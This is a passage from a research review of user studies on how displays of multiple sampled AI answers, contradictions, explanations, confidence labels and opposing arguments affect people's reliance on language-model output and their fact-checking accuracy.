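The gain appeared only after the researchers adjusted for other factors, including the share of passages that were right. Passages conflict exactly when some are right and some are wrong, so that share already determines whether there is a conflict. With two passages, the analysis can't separate the effect of a conflict from the effect of having one right passage out of two. The gain may mean only that one right passage is better than none. The lower capability ratings are more convincing because they appeared without the adjustment.

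### Who changed their answer

Lee and colleagues also calculated the switch fraction, treating the majority answer as the AI's. They report each group separately. For example, among people who began with the right answer, 3 of 3 dropped it after reading one wrong passage, 7 of 7 after two, and 8 of 9 after three. The table below pools these groups, so its totals are calculated from the published counts.

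| | Began wrong, switched to a right majority | Began right, switched to a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|
| All passages agreed | 36 of 38 (95%) | 18 of 19 (95%) |
| Two of three agreed | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

When every passage was wrong, 18 of the 19 people who had started with the right answer gave it up. When one of the three passages supported the right answer, 11 of 16 gave it up. The rate of resisting bad advice (RSR) thus rose from 5% to 31%, which is a real improvement if it holds up. But disagreement also made people less likely to correct their own mistakes, and the rate of taking good advice (RAIR) fell from 95% to 71%.

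The evidence is stronger for the harm, fewer switches to the right answer, than for the benefit, fewer switches to the wrong one. A significance test on the pooled counts (Fisher's exact test) gives p ≈ 0.01 for the harm and p ≈ 0.07 for the benefit.

This pattern makes sense if readers could tell that something was wrong but not which passage to believe. The researchers had edited the passages to be equally detailed, and readers had no way to check them. Some chose the passage that seemed "more logical" or more fluent, or that matched what they already thought. Seeing a conflict does more harm than good if it makes people equally reluctant to accept right and wrong answers and the majority answer is right more often than the reader's own.

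Lee and colleagues also give no switch fraction for the two-passage display they recommend, because two conflicting passages have no majority. The evidence about switching therefore comes from readers who saw three passages, while the evidence of better comprehension comes from readers who saw two.

These results all come from a single question, and the smallest cell of the pooled table has 16 people. Readers might do better on a question they could reason about or look up, or if they saw ten or more answers, which would show how often each one occurs.

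### Explanations raise reliance on right and wrong answers

A single response can also contradict itself, usually because its explanation conflicts with its answer. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) studied whether readers benefit from noticing such conflicts. They also studied the effects of consistent explanations, which are a useful comparison.

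They began by watching 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. ChatGPT's first response was wrong in 13 cases, and in 9 of them the person submitted the wrong answer too. Contradictions sometimes prompted people to investigate. When ChatGPT gave 2008 and then 2006 as the year of Tesla's first car, one participant questioned it for three more rounds and reached the right answer. But people also said they were more confident in an answer because ChatGPT had given it several times, even though ChatGPT can repeat a wrong answer.

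In the main experiment, 308 participants answered eight factual questions with two options each. They saw responses from a fictional AI called Theta. The researchers had prepared these responses with ChatGPT and the AI search engine Perplexity, and half of the answers were wrong. Each response came with an explanation, links to sources, both, or neither. The figures are the percentages of participants' final answers that matched Theta's.

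| | No explanation | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, no sources | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Wrong answer, no sources | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Right answer, sources | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| Wrong answer, sources | 68.2% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement in every row. But sources shown without an explanation increased agreement with right answers and reduced agreement with wrong ones, even though people opened a link in only about a quarter of cases. People agreed with many of the wrong answers because the researchers had picked questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong.

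Explanations misled people more in an earlier experiment. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, asked 80 people, 16 in each group, to judge whether claims were true. People who saw no evidence were right 61% of the time on claims ChatGPT explained correctly and 49% of the time on claims it got wrong. People who read ChatGPT's explanations were right 87% and 35% of the time, respectively. They spent about as long on the wrong explanations as on the right ones, which suggests they rarely noticed a difference.

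### Contradictions inside an explanation

Kim and colleagues had not planned to include contradictions, but some explanations contained them. One response said that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. Another said that skin contains a higher percentage of water than the lungs, but gave 64% for skin and 83% for lungs.

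People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it didn't (p = 0.002). When wrong answers came with no explanation, people agreed with them about 73% of the time, averaged over responses with and without sources. The contradictions therefore did little more than cancel the explanation's persuasive effect.

Only 3 of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contained a contradiction, which limits the result. Those three questions may have differed from the other nine in ways that made people more sceptical. The contradictions were also unusually helpful, because they supplied the facts needed to correct the answer. For example, a reader who compares 213 million with 430 million can see that Brazil has about half the population. The conflicting Nobel passages did not supply such facts.

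None of the 12 explanations for right answers contained a contradiction. The experiment could therefore measure how contradictions help people reject wrong answers, but not how often they lead people to reject right ones.

The absence of contradictions in right answers is also weak evidence of how often they occur. The researchers had told ChatGPT which answer to defend, right or wrong, and a model that has to argue for a falsehood may contradict itself more often than one that reaches a wrong answer on its own. With only 12 right answers, finding no contradictions is statistically compatible with a true rate of more than 20%.

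### Contradictions in right answers

A follow-up experiment from August 2025 included the missing case. Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, mainly studied how short videos about AI change people's beliefs. Their 604 participants also answered eight questions from the same set of 12, with responses from Theta. This time each question had four versions of the response, either right or wrong and either consistent or contradictory. Each participant saw two responses of each kind, all with explanations but no sources.

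The researchers had GPT-4o write most of the contradictions and told it to put them in the middle of the text, where a careful reader would notice them but a skimmer might not. For example, one response correctly said that people can scuba dive at the sunken city of Port Royal in Jamaica, but added that the government had completely banned diving there.

| | Consistent | Contradictory |
|---|---|---|
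| Final answers that match Theta's | 85% | 62% |
| Correct final answers | 45.1% | 44.9% |
| Wanted to ask a follow-up question | 22% | 43% |
| Time per question | 57 seconds | 77 seconds |

Contradictions made people much less likely to accept the answer, but no more accurate (p = 0.904). Chen and colleagues conclude that people relied less on contradictory responses even when the answer was right. Their main analysis did not test whether contradictions affected right and wrong answers differently, but the accuracy figures allow an estimate. Each question had two options, so rejecting Theta's answer was correct only when Theta was wrong, which was half the time in both columns. For accuracy to stay the same, agreement must have fallen by about 23 percentage points on both right and wrong answers. The published averages suggest a fall from roughly 80% to 57% on right answers and from 90%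 to 67% on wrong ones.

This design largely fills the gap left by the earlier experiment. The results show that false alarms do harm, and that on these questions the harm per response was about as large as the benefit. The design also removes the worry about unusual questions, since every question appeared in all four versions. It can't show how often contradictions are false alarms in ordinary use, because the researchers made them equally common in right and wrong answers.

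These contradictions are therefore as uninformative as the randomly placed admissions of doubt in the medical experiment, yet those admissions improved accuracy. One likely reason is that people in that experiment could search the web. People reading Theta's responses spent 20 more seconds on a contradictory one, but they could do little with that time because the responses had no links and any follow-up questions they wrote got no reply.

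One of the videos, which described language models as machines, made people warier of contradictions. People who watched it agreed with contradictory responses 57% of the time.

When people can't check an answer, a contradiction on a two-option question helps overall only if more than half of the contradictory answers are wrong. This assumes, as the estimate suggests, that contradictions reduce people's agreement with right and wrong answers equally. Suppose a model is wrong on 100 of 1,000 such questions and contradicts itself in a quarter of its wrong answers, as in the experiment by Kim and colleagues. Users then get 25 useful warnings. If 2.8% of the 900 right answers also contain a contradiction, users get about 25 false alarms too, and the benefit disappears. Twelve right answers are too few to show whether the true rate is above or below 2.8%.

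### Arguments for and against every answer

Another approach is to create conflict deliberately by showing arguments for and against every answer. Because every answer comes with a conflict, its presence doesn't indicate whether the answer is right, and readers have to decide which argument is stronger.

Si and colleagues tested this by having ChatGPT explain why each claim was true and why it was false, without giving a verdict. People relied less on wrong explanations, but on claims where ChatGPT's ordinary one-sided explanation was right, their accuracy fell from 87% to 73%. Overall, they did no better than people who read passages from Wikipedia.

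The argument for the wrong side can rest on an invented flaw. One true claim was that a single spacecraft has visited Neptune and that the planet has more than 13 moons. ChatGPT argued against it by saying that Neptune has 14 moons, "contradicting the claim that it has more than 13 moons". A reader who stops to think will reject this, but a less obvious error could be persuasive.

A newer experiment, reported in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, is more favourable. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, wrote the answers, and another DeepSeek model wrote the arguments. Each group had 25 people, and each person judged four right and four wrong answers. The table leaves out a fifth group, which saw a summary of the model's reasoning.

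| | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues describe the two-sided display as the only one that helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Compared with the answer alone, it improved both figures by about seven percentage points each, but that is roughly one standard error in groups of this size, so chance could easily explain the result. People judged 60.4% of the answers correctly with the two-sided display, the same as with the model's full reasoning.

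The benefit may depend on what readers already know. When people thought they might solve a problem with more time, they judged 64% of the answers correctly after reading both arguments and 47% after seeing only the answer. When they said they knew the answer immediately, they judged 62% correctly with both arguments and 80% with the answer alone. People rarely said this, so the second comparison is especially uncertain, but it raises the possibility that a well-written argument against a right answer can lead people to reject what they know.

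## Interfaces for comparing many sampled answers

People who read the conflicting passages about Nobel laureates had to spot the differences themselves, which is manageable with two or three short passages but much harder with twenty long ones. In *RELIC*, Cheng, Sachan and colleagues (2024) built a program that compares the samples and marks the results in the text of one answer. They first posted the work in 2023, and most of it uses InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT.

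### How RELIC checks a long answer

Long answers are often partly right, so a single score for the whole text isn't much help. RELIC checks one claim at a time:

1. The program sends the same question to the model many times and displays one of the answers.
2. InstructGPT splits each sentence of that answer into simple claims. A sentence about the footballer Rodrigo Hernández yields five, including that he is Spanish and that he plays for Manchester City.
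3. A second model compares each claim with every other sample, which may support the claim, contradict it or do neither.
4. InstructGPT turns the claim into a question, such as "What is Rodrigo's nationality?", and another model looks for an answer in each sample.
5. The program groups answers with the same meaning, such as "Spanish" and "from Spain", much as semantic entropy does, and counts the samples in each group.

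The user sees a small bar above each key word. Blue represents samples that support the word, orange those that contradict it, and empty space those that don't mention it. Clicking a bar shows the alternatives, and from there the user can go to the sentences they came from. The user can also select a passage the program left unmarked, or edit the answer and get new bars.

Cheng and colleagues tested this kind of support score on biographies whose claims people had already labelled true or false. The score's AUROC for telling true claims from false ones, where 0.5 is chance, averaged 0.86 for InstructGPT and 0.76 for ChatGPT. On average, 63% of ChatGPT's samples supported a true claim and 28% supported a false one. Many samples leave out a true detail, so a short blue bar is weak evidence of an error.

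The researchers also inspected the best-supported claims that had been labeled false. Nearly half of InstructGPT's and 71% of ChatGPT's were true. The others were real errors that RELIC would have shown as well supported, such as the claim that Takeo Miki, Japan's 66th prime minister, was its 41st.

### What RELIC's users did

Before designing RELIC, the researchers watched five people check facts in OpenAI's Playground, where users can rerun a prompt and see how probable each word was. Four looked at the word probabilities and agreed that these were not enough to judge a statement, because a low probability may reflect only a choice of wording, such as "footballer" over "football player".

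All five also reran the prompts, but none drew more than five samples per question. One said that even with ten samples they would pick three at random to read. Another disliked having to go back and forth and "memorize everything".

They also differed in how much inconsistency they would accept. Two trusted a claim if more samples supported it than contradicted it. One rejected any claim that a sample contradicted but accepted claims that some samples left out. Another rejected claims that appeared in few samples, even if no sample contradicted them. A single threshold for warnings would therefore suit only some users, which is a good reason to show support, contradiction and omission separately.

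Ten other people used RELIC to check and correct InstructGPT's biography of Don Featherstone. On seven-point scales, they rated RELIC 5.7 for ease of use and 5.9 for enjoyment, but only 4.6 for how confident they felt using it. All of them edited the text more than once. Some made doubtful claims vaguer. For example, two changed his birthplace from "Leominster, Massachusetts" to "Massachusetts". Featherstone was born in Worcester, Massachusetts, which only one sample supported, so this edit removed an error that choosing the most common answer would have kept.

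Cheng and colleagues conclude that RELIC helps users verify text better, but their study doesn't establish this because it used one biography, had no comparison group and did not count the errors that people caught or missed. One participant said, "I felt comfortable when seeing all orange bars turn into blue." That comfort may be misplaced, because editing until every bar is blue makes the text agree with the model's other answers, which may also be wrong. Three participants wanted evidence from outside the model.

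### Ten answers side by side

In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) left more of the comparison to the user. Their 19 participants, nearly all Harvard students, each got one of four questions: who invented the lightbulb, whether and why Jupiter is denser than Saturn, how to keep a healthy work-life balance, or a logic puzzle. In varying order, each person saw one GPT-4 answer, ten answers, and another ten with similar sentences highlighted in the same colour. Questionnaires filled in after each display showed no significant differences in workload, trust in the system or how human it seemed.

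Interview participants had strong and conflicting reactions. One person who kept getting the same main answer about Jupiter said, "I wouldn't even check Google." Another thought the consistency meant the model might be drawing on a reliable source. Someone who saw conflicting answers to the logic puzzle concluded that the model "has no idea what it's talking about", but a participant with the lightbulb question took varied answers as a sign of wide knowledge, "whether some of the facts are true or not".

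The logic puzzle shows the danger of treating agreement as proof. The task is to work out which of three women has an elder brother. Keira is the oldest child in her family, and Clarissa is the youngest in hers and has a brother, so the answer is Clarissa. Eight of the ten answers without highlighting began by naming Keira, although some went on to contradict themselves. A reader who counted the opening sentences would have chosen the wrong woman.

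### Why 19 people can't show that there is no effect

Suppose that seeing ten answers lowers trust by half a point on a seven-point scale, and that the change has a standard deviation of one point across people. A simple before-and-after comparison of 19 people would find a significant difference only about 54% of the time. If the true drop were 0.3 points, that rate would fall to about 24%. Even a measured change of zero would be compatible with a true rise or fall of nearly half a point. Swoopes and colleagues acknowledge that they may have had too few participants.

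A larger study could also find no average change in trust even if the display had large effects, because those effects could cancel out. For example, agreement might raise trust among people who had an easy question, while conflict lowered it among people who had a puzzle. The researchers compared the questions and found a few differences with p-values below 0.05, but they ran many such tests and present them only as hints for future work.

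The design may also have hidden an effect, because each person answered the same question under all three displays. About half had read twenty answers before they saw the single one, and they probably remembered how much the answers varied. Swoopes and colleagues don't report how often people answered correctly, so the study can't show whether seeing ten answers improves decisions.

### Highlighting what the answers share

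The highlighting came from an earlier project by some of the same researchers. For *Supporting Sensemaking of Large Language Model Outputs at Scale*, Gero, Swoopes and colleagues (2024) wrote a program that scores each pair of sentences by how many words they share, relative to their length. Starting with the most similar pair, it groups similar sentences that occur at about the same point in their answers. At least 70% of the sentences in a group must come from different answers. The program then highlights each group in its own colour.

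In a study with 24 graduate students, Gero and colleagues compared a plain list with an interface that offered a grid and several kinds of highlighting. When people chose among nine versions of an email, the new interface did not significantly change how long they took or how willing they were to send the result. With the new interface, they found more differences between 25 answers from GPT-3.5 and 25 from GPT-4, but they also spent longer on that task (9.7 minutes instead of 8.8), which may explain part of the gain. Ten short answers, as in the Harvard study, may be too few for highlighting to help much.

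Highlighting failed when the answers were too varied, as with poems, because the program found nothing to colour. When the answers were too similar, it coloured so much text that the groups were hard to tell apart.

Shared wording can also hide a contradiction. "Keira has an elder brother" and "Clarissa has an elder brother" share four of their five words and come at the start of their answers, so the program might well give them the same colour. One participant in Gero and colleagues' study said they didn't finish reading a sentence if they had already seen a similar one in that colour. This saves time when people want an overview, but someone looking for errors could miss the word that differs.

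### A test that counted errors

*Surfacing Variations to Calibrate Perceived Reliability of MLLM-generated Image Descriptions* (Chen, Iyer and Pavel, 2025) tested whether seeing several answers helps people find mistakes. The 15 participants regularly used AI to describe images and were blind or had very little sight, so they couldn't check a description by looking. The researchers chose nine difficult images and had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet describe each one three times.

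For some images, participants saw a single description, and for others they saw a list of all nine. For the rest, they saw two merged texts written by another model. One text combined the variants, as in "a marble or glass or wood top", and the other summarised where the descriptions agreed and disagreed, and which details only some of them mentioned. Participants had four minutes per image to report anything unreliable. Each display was used in 45 trials.

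| | One description | List of nine | Merged texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable claims reported per image | 0.53 | 2.24 | 2.62 |
| Correct reports of false or speculative claims | 18 | 69 | 91 |
| False alarms | 5 | 17 | 13 |
| Perceived reliability (1 to 7) | 5.78 | 4.76 | 3.93 |

People made significantly more reports with either display of nine descriptions than with a single description. Their reports were also about as accurate or slightly more so, so they were not simply objecting to everything. Excluding matters of opinion and irrelevant comments, 78% of reports were correct with one description, 80% with the list and 88% with the merged texts.

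The gain is hard to measure, though, because nine descriptions contain more mistakes than one. Chen and colleagues counted the mistakes people reported, but not what share of all the mistakes those were. A fairer test would mark the errors in one description in advance, then measure how many of those errors people catch with and without the other eight descriptions. Because the images were difficult, warnings were also more likely to be justified than in everyday use.

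About 95% of the reports made with several descriptions relied on an inconsistency. An error repeated in all nine descriptions would probably have gone unnoticed, even though the descriptions came from three companies' models.

### Whole answers or single claims

Showing whole answers lets readers see the reasoning in each one and judge whether it is consistent. This suits short answers, but the work grows quickly with the number of answers. Ten answers take about ten times as long to read as one, and there are 45 pairs to compare. Comparing is harder for people who use screen readers, because they hear the answers one after another and can't glance back. Even with much shorter texts, readers in the Nobel experiment seemed to gain more from two passages than from three.

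Checking single claims shows readers where to look, and RELIC reduces their work further by comparing the other sampled answers with one displayed answer. But RELIC misses anything the displayed answer omits. If nine samples warned a cook to keep the thermometer away from the bone and the displayed answer did not, no bar would appear for that warning. The summary that Chen and colleagues tested could show such a detail because it also listed points that only some descriptions mentioned.

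### Raw text or a summary

Summaries save reading but lose detail. In *Beyond One Output*, Reif, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured this trade-off with GROVE, a tool that draws many outputs as one branching diagram. Words the outputs share merge into a single point, and the paths separate where the outputs differ. In three experiments with 40 to 47 people each, participants used both the diagram and a plain list to study AI-written descriptions of monsters and places for a fantasy game.

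The diagram made people 12 percentage points more accurate at judging which of two sets was more varied. The list made them about 6 points more accurate on questions about one set, such as which name appeared most often, and 10 points more accurate at finding specific differences between two sets. These scores measure how well people understood what the model had written. Because the monsters were imaginary, no description could be factually wrong. For someone checking facts, the results suggest that a diagram can show that the samples disagree, but that the exact conflict is easier to find in the text.

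A single number leaves out even more. In *Estimating LLM Consistency*, Wu, Lin and colleagues (2025) found in a study of 2,976 people that automatic measures of consistency typically don't match people's impressions very well. A reader shown "80% agreement" might therefore have judged the answers to be much more or less consistent after reading them. RELIC links each bar to the sentences behind it so that users can check the comparison, which matters because the models that compare the answers also make mistakes.

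### Always visible or on request

If people must ask for more samples, many will never see any. All ten of RELIC's users said they would never deliberately rerun a question in ChatGPT or the Playground to compare the answers. As a compromise, RELIC keeps the bars in view and shows the other samples in detail when the user clicks. Even so, four users rarely opened the separate list of claims, and one said the highlighted text took almost all their attention. None of these studies compared a display that is always visible with one that users have to open, so the evidence for RELIC's compromise comes only from what people said and did with a single design.

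A display that is always visible must be short, and people may misread it. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, interviewed eight chatbot users about labels such as "high confidence" and "85%". Some read the percentage as the chance that the answer was right, and others as the share of the answer that was accurate or came from the source. One assumed that high confidence meant the system had double-checked the answer, so the user wouldn't need to.

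## Fact-checkers shown agreement scores and rival answers

Jain and colleagues tested a confidence label based on how much the AI's sampled answers agreed. They also used the same score, without displaying it, to decide which questions to give to people and which to leave to the AI. Assigning questions this way improved the results, but adding the score to what people saw did not.

### Fifty checks of one sentence

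The task was to judge whether single sentences written by Google's chatbot Gemini were accurate. A typical one, from an answer about why some lakes are green, is "These elements act as fertilizers for algae." The sentences came from replies to real users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained fact-checkers labelled 1,918 of them, three to a sentence, and the researchers treated the majority label as correct.

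The AI fact-checker was a version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that had learned from fact-checks written by people. It works in five steps:

1. It splits the sentence into separate factual claims.
2. It searches the web for pages that support or contradict each claim.
3. It selects word-for-word quotations from the results as evidence.
4. It explains what the evidence implies for each claim.
5. It gives a verdict on each claim and on the sentence, which passes only if every claim does.

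A program ran the whole procedure 50 times for each sentence and discarded outputs in the wrong format, which left 33 on average. The most common verdict became the AI's answer, and its share of the valid outputs became the confidence. For example, if 20 of 33 outputs rated a sentence accurate, the answer was "accurate" with 61% confidence. There were only two verdicts, so the program could count them without grouping answers by meaning, and the confidence could not fall below 50%. Each run searched separately, so outputs could disagree because the runs found different pages or because they processed the same page differently.

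### Sending uncertain sentences to people

Under the routing rule, the AI's verdict stands if the confidence is above 62%, and otherwise people decide. With 33 valid outputs, a split of 21 to 12 (64%) stays with the AI and a split of 20 to 13 goes to people.

Routing sent 280 sentences to people. The AI judged 60.5% of these correctly, while the majority vote of several unaided people was correct on 71.3% (p = 0.006). Across all 1,918 sentences, accuracy was 87.7% for the AI alone, 80.6% for people alone, and 89.3% with routing. The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

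| AI's confidence | Sentences | AI errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 62% or below | 280 | 111 | 39.5% |
| Above 62% | 1,638 | 125 | 7.6% |

Sample agreement picked out 15% of the sentences, which contained nearly half of the AI's errors. People never saw the other 125 errors, because most of the AI's outputs gave the same wrong verdict. Even if people had judged all 280 sentences perfectly, accuracy would have been only 93.5%.

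The gain of 1.6 percentage points may be slightly overstated, because Jain and colleagues chose the threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the gain. But routing beat the AI alone at a range of thresholds below 74%, so the improvement doesn't depend on one particular threshold.

### Ten ways to help the people who decide

Jain and colleagues next tested whether the AI could also help people with the sentences it was unsure about. They divided people recruited online into ten groups of about 72 each. One group saw none of the AI's output, and the other nine saw different parts of it. Everyone could search the web.

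The table gives the results for the 280 uncertain sentences. "Better" and "worse" mean significantly more or less accurate than the unaided group. The columns split the results by whether the AI's verdict was right, even for displays that didn't show the verdict.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results | No significant change | No significant change |
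| Search results and selected evidence | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no significant change) |
| Evidence and reasoning | Better | No significant change |
| Evidence, reasoning and confidence | Better | No significant change |
| Verdict | Better | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% (better) | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% (better) | Worse |
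| Two opposed arguments | No significant change | No significant change |

These are averages for individual people, who do worse than majority votes. (The 71.3% in the first row matches the earlier majority-vote figure by coincidence.) Unaided individuals correctly judged 67.3% of the uncertain sentences overall. Search results with selected evidence raised this to 73.3% (p = 0.023), the only significant overall gain from any display.

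Each person judged a sentence only once, so the experiment can't measure a switch fraction. It measures overreliance by comparing groups instead. If people who see a display do worse than unaided people on the sentences the AI got wrong, the display has misled them.

### What the verdict did to people's judgment

Displays that combined a verdict with reasoning raised accuracy most when the AI was right and lowered it most when the AI was wrong (p < 0.001). People who saw evidence, reasoning and the verdict were right 69.8% of the time overall. They were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, so they must have been right only about 45% of the time when it was wrong, compared with 61.5% for unaided people. Showing the verdict and confidence without reasoning also lowered accuracy when the AI was wrong, but by less (p = 0.042).

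Warnings did not prevent this. A tutorial told participants that the AI could make mistakes, the box around its output was headed "Experimental", and the verdict came with the note "could be incorrect".

In a follow-up, some participants could double their pay by getting at least 80% of their ratings right. Among unaided people, those offered the bonus correctly rated 67% of the sentences the AI got wrong, compared with 61% for those not offered it (p = 0.049). But people offered the bonus who saw the evidence, reasoning and verdict still did much worse on those sentences than unaided people did (p < 0.001).

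The results don't show that adding a confidence score to the verdict lowered accuracy further when the AI was wrong. The verdict with a score significantly lowered accuracy in those cases and the verdict alone did not, but this can happen even when two effects are almost the same size. The verdict with a score cut the odds of a correct answer (correct answers divided by wrong ones) by about 30%. The verdict alone cut them by between 16% and 29%, based on the published range for the displays without significant harm. Even the widest gap this allows could easily be chance.

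In the displays with reasoning, too, the score did not appear to make things worse. The verdict cut the odds by about 54% without a confidence score and 47% with one. Wrong verdicts can also mislead people when no score is shown. Xu, Han and colleagues (2024), in *On the Role of Large Language Models in Crowdsourcing Misinformation Assessment*, found that wrong labels from a language model misled people judging whether statements were true, although these people were less confident when they made such mistakes.

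The experiment shows that a low confidence score didn't protect people enough. The scores on these sentences never exceeded 62%, and the paper's example label describes 65% as "low". People who saw the verdict beside such a label still did worse than people who saw neither.

### Evidence without a conclusion

Selected evidence was the only display that helped people when the AI was right without making them less accurate when it was wrong. One likely reason is that an AI can find the right facts but draw the wrong conclusion from them. In an example from the paper, the AI checks whether strawberries are a good source of vitamin C and quotes a database figure of 58.8 mg per 100 g and health advice that adults need 40 mg a day. A reader with those two numbers can judge the claim whatever verdict the AI gives.

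Jain and colleagues count the AI as wrong whenever its final verdict is wrong, but in many of those cases the evidence it showed may have been good. So the experiment doesn't show that people can cope with misleading evidence. Showing evidence worked better than showing the verdict with confidence (p = 0.043) or the opposed arguments (p = 0.003), but its lead over the other displays could have been chance.

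The older experiment by Si and colleagues had a similar result. People who read only Wikipedia passages correctly judged 79% of the claims that ChatGPT explained correctly and 54% of the claims it got wrong. Another group, who saw the same passages along with ChatGPT's explanation, correctly judged 87% and 43%. In these small groups, adding the explanation seemed to help when it was right and hurt when it was wrong.

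Evidence takes longer to use than an explanation. People spent 2.5 minutes on each claim with the passages and one minute with the explanation alone. In the Google DeepMind experiment, people were slower with each of the nine displays than when working unaided, and slowest with search results.

People may be willing to take the time to check evidence if it is close at hand. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) showed 208 people an AI's verdicts on claims from fact-checking websites, with two documents that opened within the same page. Nearly two-thirds opened both documents for every claim, but participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment seldom opened links to outside sources.

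In this experiment, written explanations did not make people significantly more likely to use the AI's verdict, whether that verdict was right or wrong. Warren and colleagues suggest that access to the evidence kept people critical. But every participant saw a verdict, so the experiment can't show how many people the verdict itself misled.

### Two opposed arguments

The opposing arguments in the Google DeepMind experiment came from real disagreement among the samples. For each sentence, a program picked the best-rated output that called it accurate and the best-rated one that called it inaccurate, then showed people both in full but without the confidence. People saw one argument for each side whatever the split, so they could not tell whether 20 of the 33 outputs supported a verdict or only 13.

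This display neither helped people when the AI was right nor misled them when it was wrong. Overall accuracy was 64.9%, not significantly different from the 67.3% of unaided people. These figures could mean either that readers weighed the two arguments and found them equally convincing, or that they skipped them because the display had about twice as much text as the next longest one.

Si and colleagues found that two-sided arguments raised people's accuracy from 35% to 56% where ChatGPT's ordinary one-sided explanation was wrong (p = 0.009), but lowered it where that explanation was right.

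Replacing the AI's explanation with arguments for both sides raised people's accuracy by 21 points on claims the AI got wrong and lowered it by 14 points on claims it got right. These effects cancel out when the AI is wrong 40% of the time. ChatGPT's explanations were wrong on only 22% of the claims, so people would get fewer answers right overall with arguments for both sides. The Google DeepMind fact-checker was wrong on 39.5% of its uncertain sentences. If people reacted the same way there, two opposed arguments would do about as well as one argument for the AI's verdict.

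Si and colleagues also asked people how they had decided. In about 42% of the explanations, people said they had compared how convincing the two sides were. In another 27%, they had noticed that both sides ended up supporting the same answer. For example, when ChatGPT had to argue that only one original sled from the film *Citizen Kane* had been verified and sold, it wrote that there was more than one. This clue depends on the model arguing badly for the wrong side, so it may disappear with stronger models.

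Without such a clue, readers may be unable to tell which argument is right. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins. ChatGPT ranked him third when arguing for the claim and fifth, which is correct, when arguing against it, citing Wikipedia both times. A reader could settle this in seconds by checking a list of managers by career wins, but not by rereading the arguments.

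A newer experiment gives more support for showing people opposed arguments. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known topics in science and technology over three rounds. Each participant chose between two statements, read one debate and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028). When a single copy argued for one of the statements and answered questions, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change that could easily be due to chance.

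Several differences might explain why debate helped here. The debaters could answer each other, and each turn was at most 100 words, so people had less reason to skip the text. About half of the participants also started with a false belief about the general topic, which left many errors to correct. The final accuracy of 57.6% is still not much better than guessing between two statements. Carro and colleagues did not include a group that saw only evidence, although such a group did best in the fact-checking experiment.

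### People who had more practice

Jain and colleagues collected more ratings with the evidence display to take majority votes. On the uncertain sentences, these votes were right 84.5% of the time. Using them in the routing rule raised accuracy on the whole set to 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for unaided votes (p = 0.001).

Some of that gain probably came from practice. The unaided votes came from the study's first round, while people who had taken part in earlier rounds could join the new one. A later round, with about 470 people per display, included its own unaided group. Individuals in that group judged 74.1% of the uncertain sentences correctly, up from 67.3% before. Evidence no longer made a significant difference. With routing, accuracy was 90.3% using unaided majority votes and 90.5% using majority votes from people who saw evidence.

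The display with evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence score now lowered people's overall accuracy to 70.0% (p = 0.004). The same display without the confidence score did not significantly lower accuracy, but again this doesn't show that the score caused the drop.

The more accurate people are, the more their accuracy falls if they follow an unreliable verdict. Someone who adopted the AI's verdict on every uncertain sentence would have been right 60.5% of the time, about 7 percentage points below the average person in the earlier round and about 14 below in the later one. A display that helps beginners may therefore need to be tested again once they have experience. Sampura Research, a nonprofit founded by researchers who left Google DeepMind, is continuing this work and plans to start by building better judges.

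### The model's two likeliest answers

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* tested routing on a much wider range of questions, including graduate-level science, web research, reading long stories and spotting deceptive AI assistants. Xu and colleagues sampled 20 answers per question from GPT-5-mini. They routed by the model's stated confidence, averaged over the samples that gave the most common answer, because this average predicted errors somewhat better than sample agreement did.

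Routing questions between people and the AI raised accuracy only slightly, from 68.9% for the AI alone to 69.3% for the best version, and the study was far too small to detect such a difference. People's majority votes were right only 49.9% of the time. People were right and the AI wrong on just 8.9% of the questions, so even perfect routing could have added at most about nine points.

The researchers then tried to help people with the questions on which the model was least confident. They asked GPT-5-mini for its two most likely answers and a short explanation of each, and showed both to 46 people. Because the researchers asked for two answers instead of sampling them, the model had to supply a rival answer even when it would have given the same answer every time. People therefore couldn't tell from the display whether the model's answers varied.

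| | Unaided | With two answers | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI right (46 questions) | 43.5% | 60.9% | +17.4 points (p = 0.006) |
| AI wrong (76 questions) | 19.3% | 24.6% | +5.3 points (p = 0.213) |
| All 122 questions | 28.4% | 38.3% | +9.9 points |

People shown two answers were about as accurate as the model, which got 37.7% of these questions right. Most of the improvement came from questions the model could already answer. The gain was smaller when several people voted, with the accuracy of majority votes rising only from 35.2% to 38.5%.

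When the model's most common answer was wrong, people still adopted one of its two suggestions 61% of the time. They were right in 22.0% of those cases, presumably because one of the suggestions was sometimes correct. When they rejected the suggestions, they were right in 28.9% of cases.

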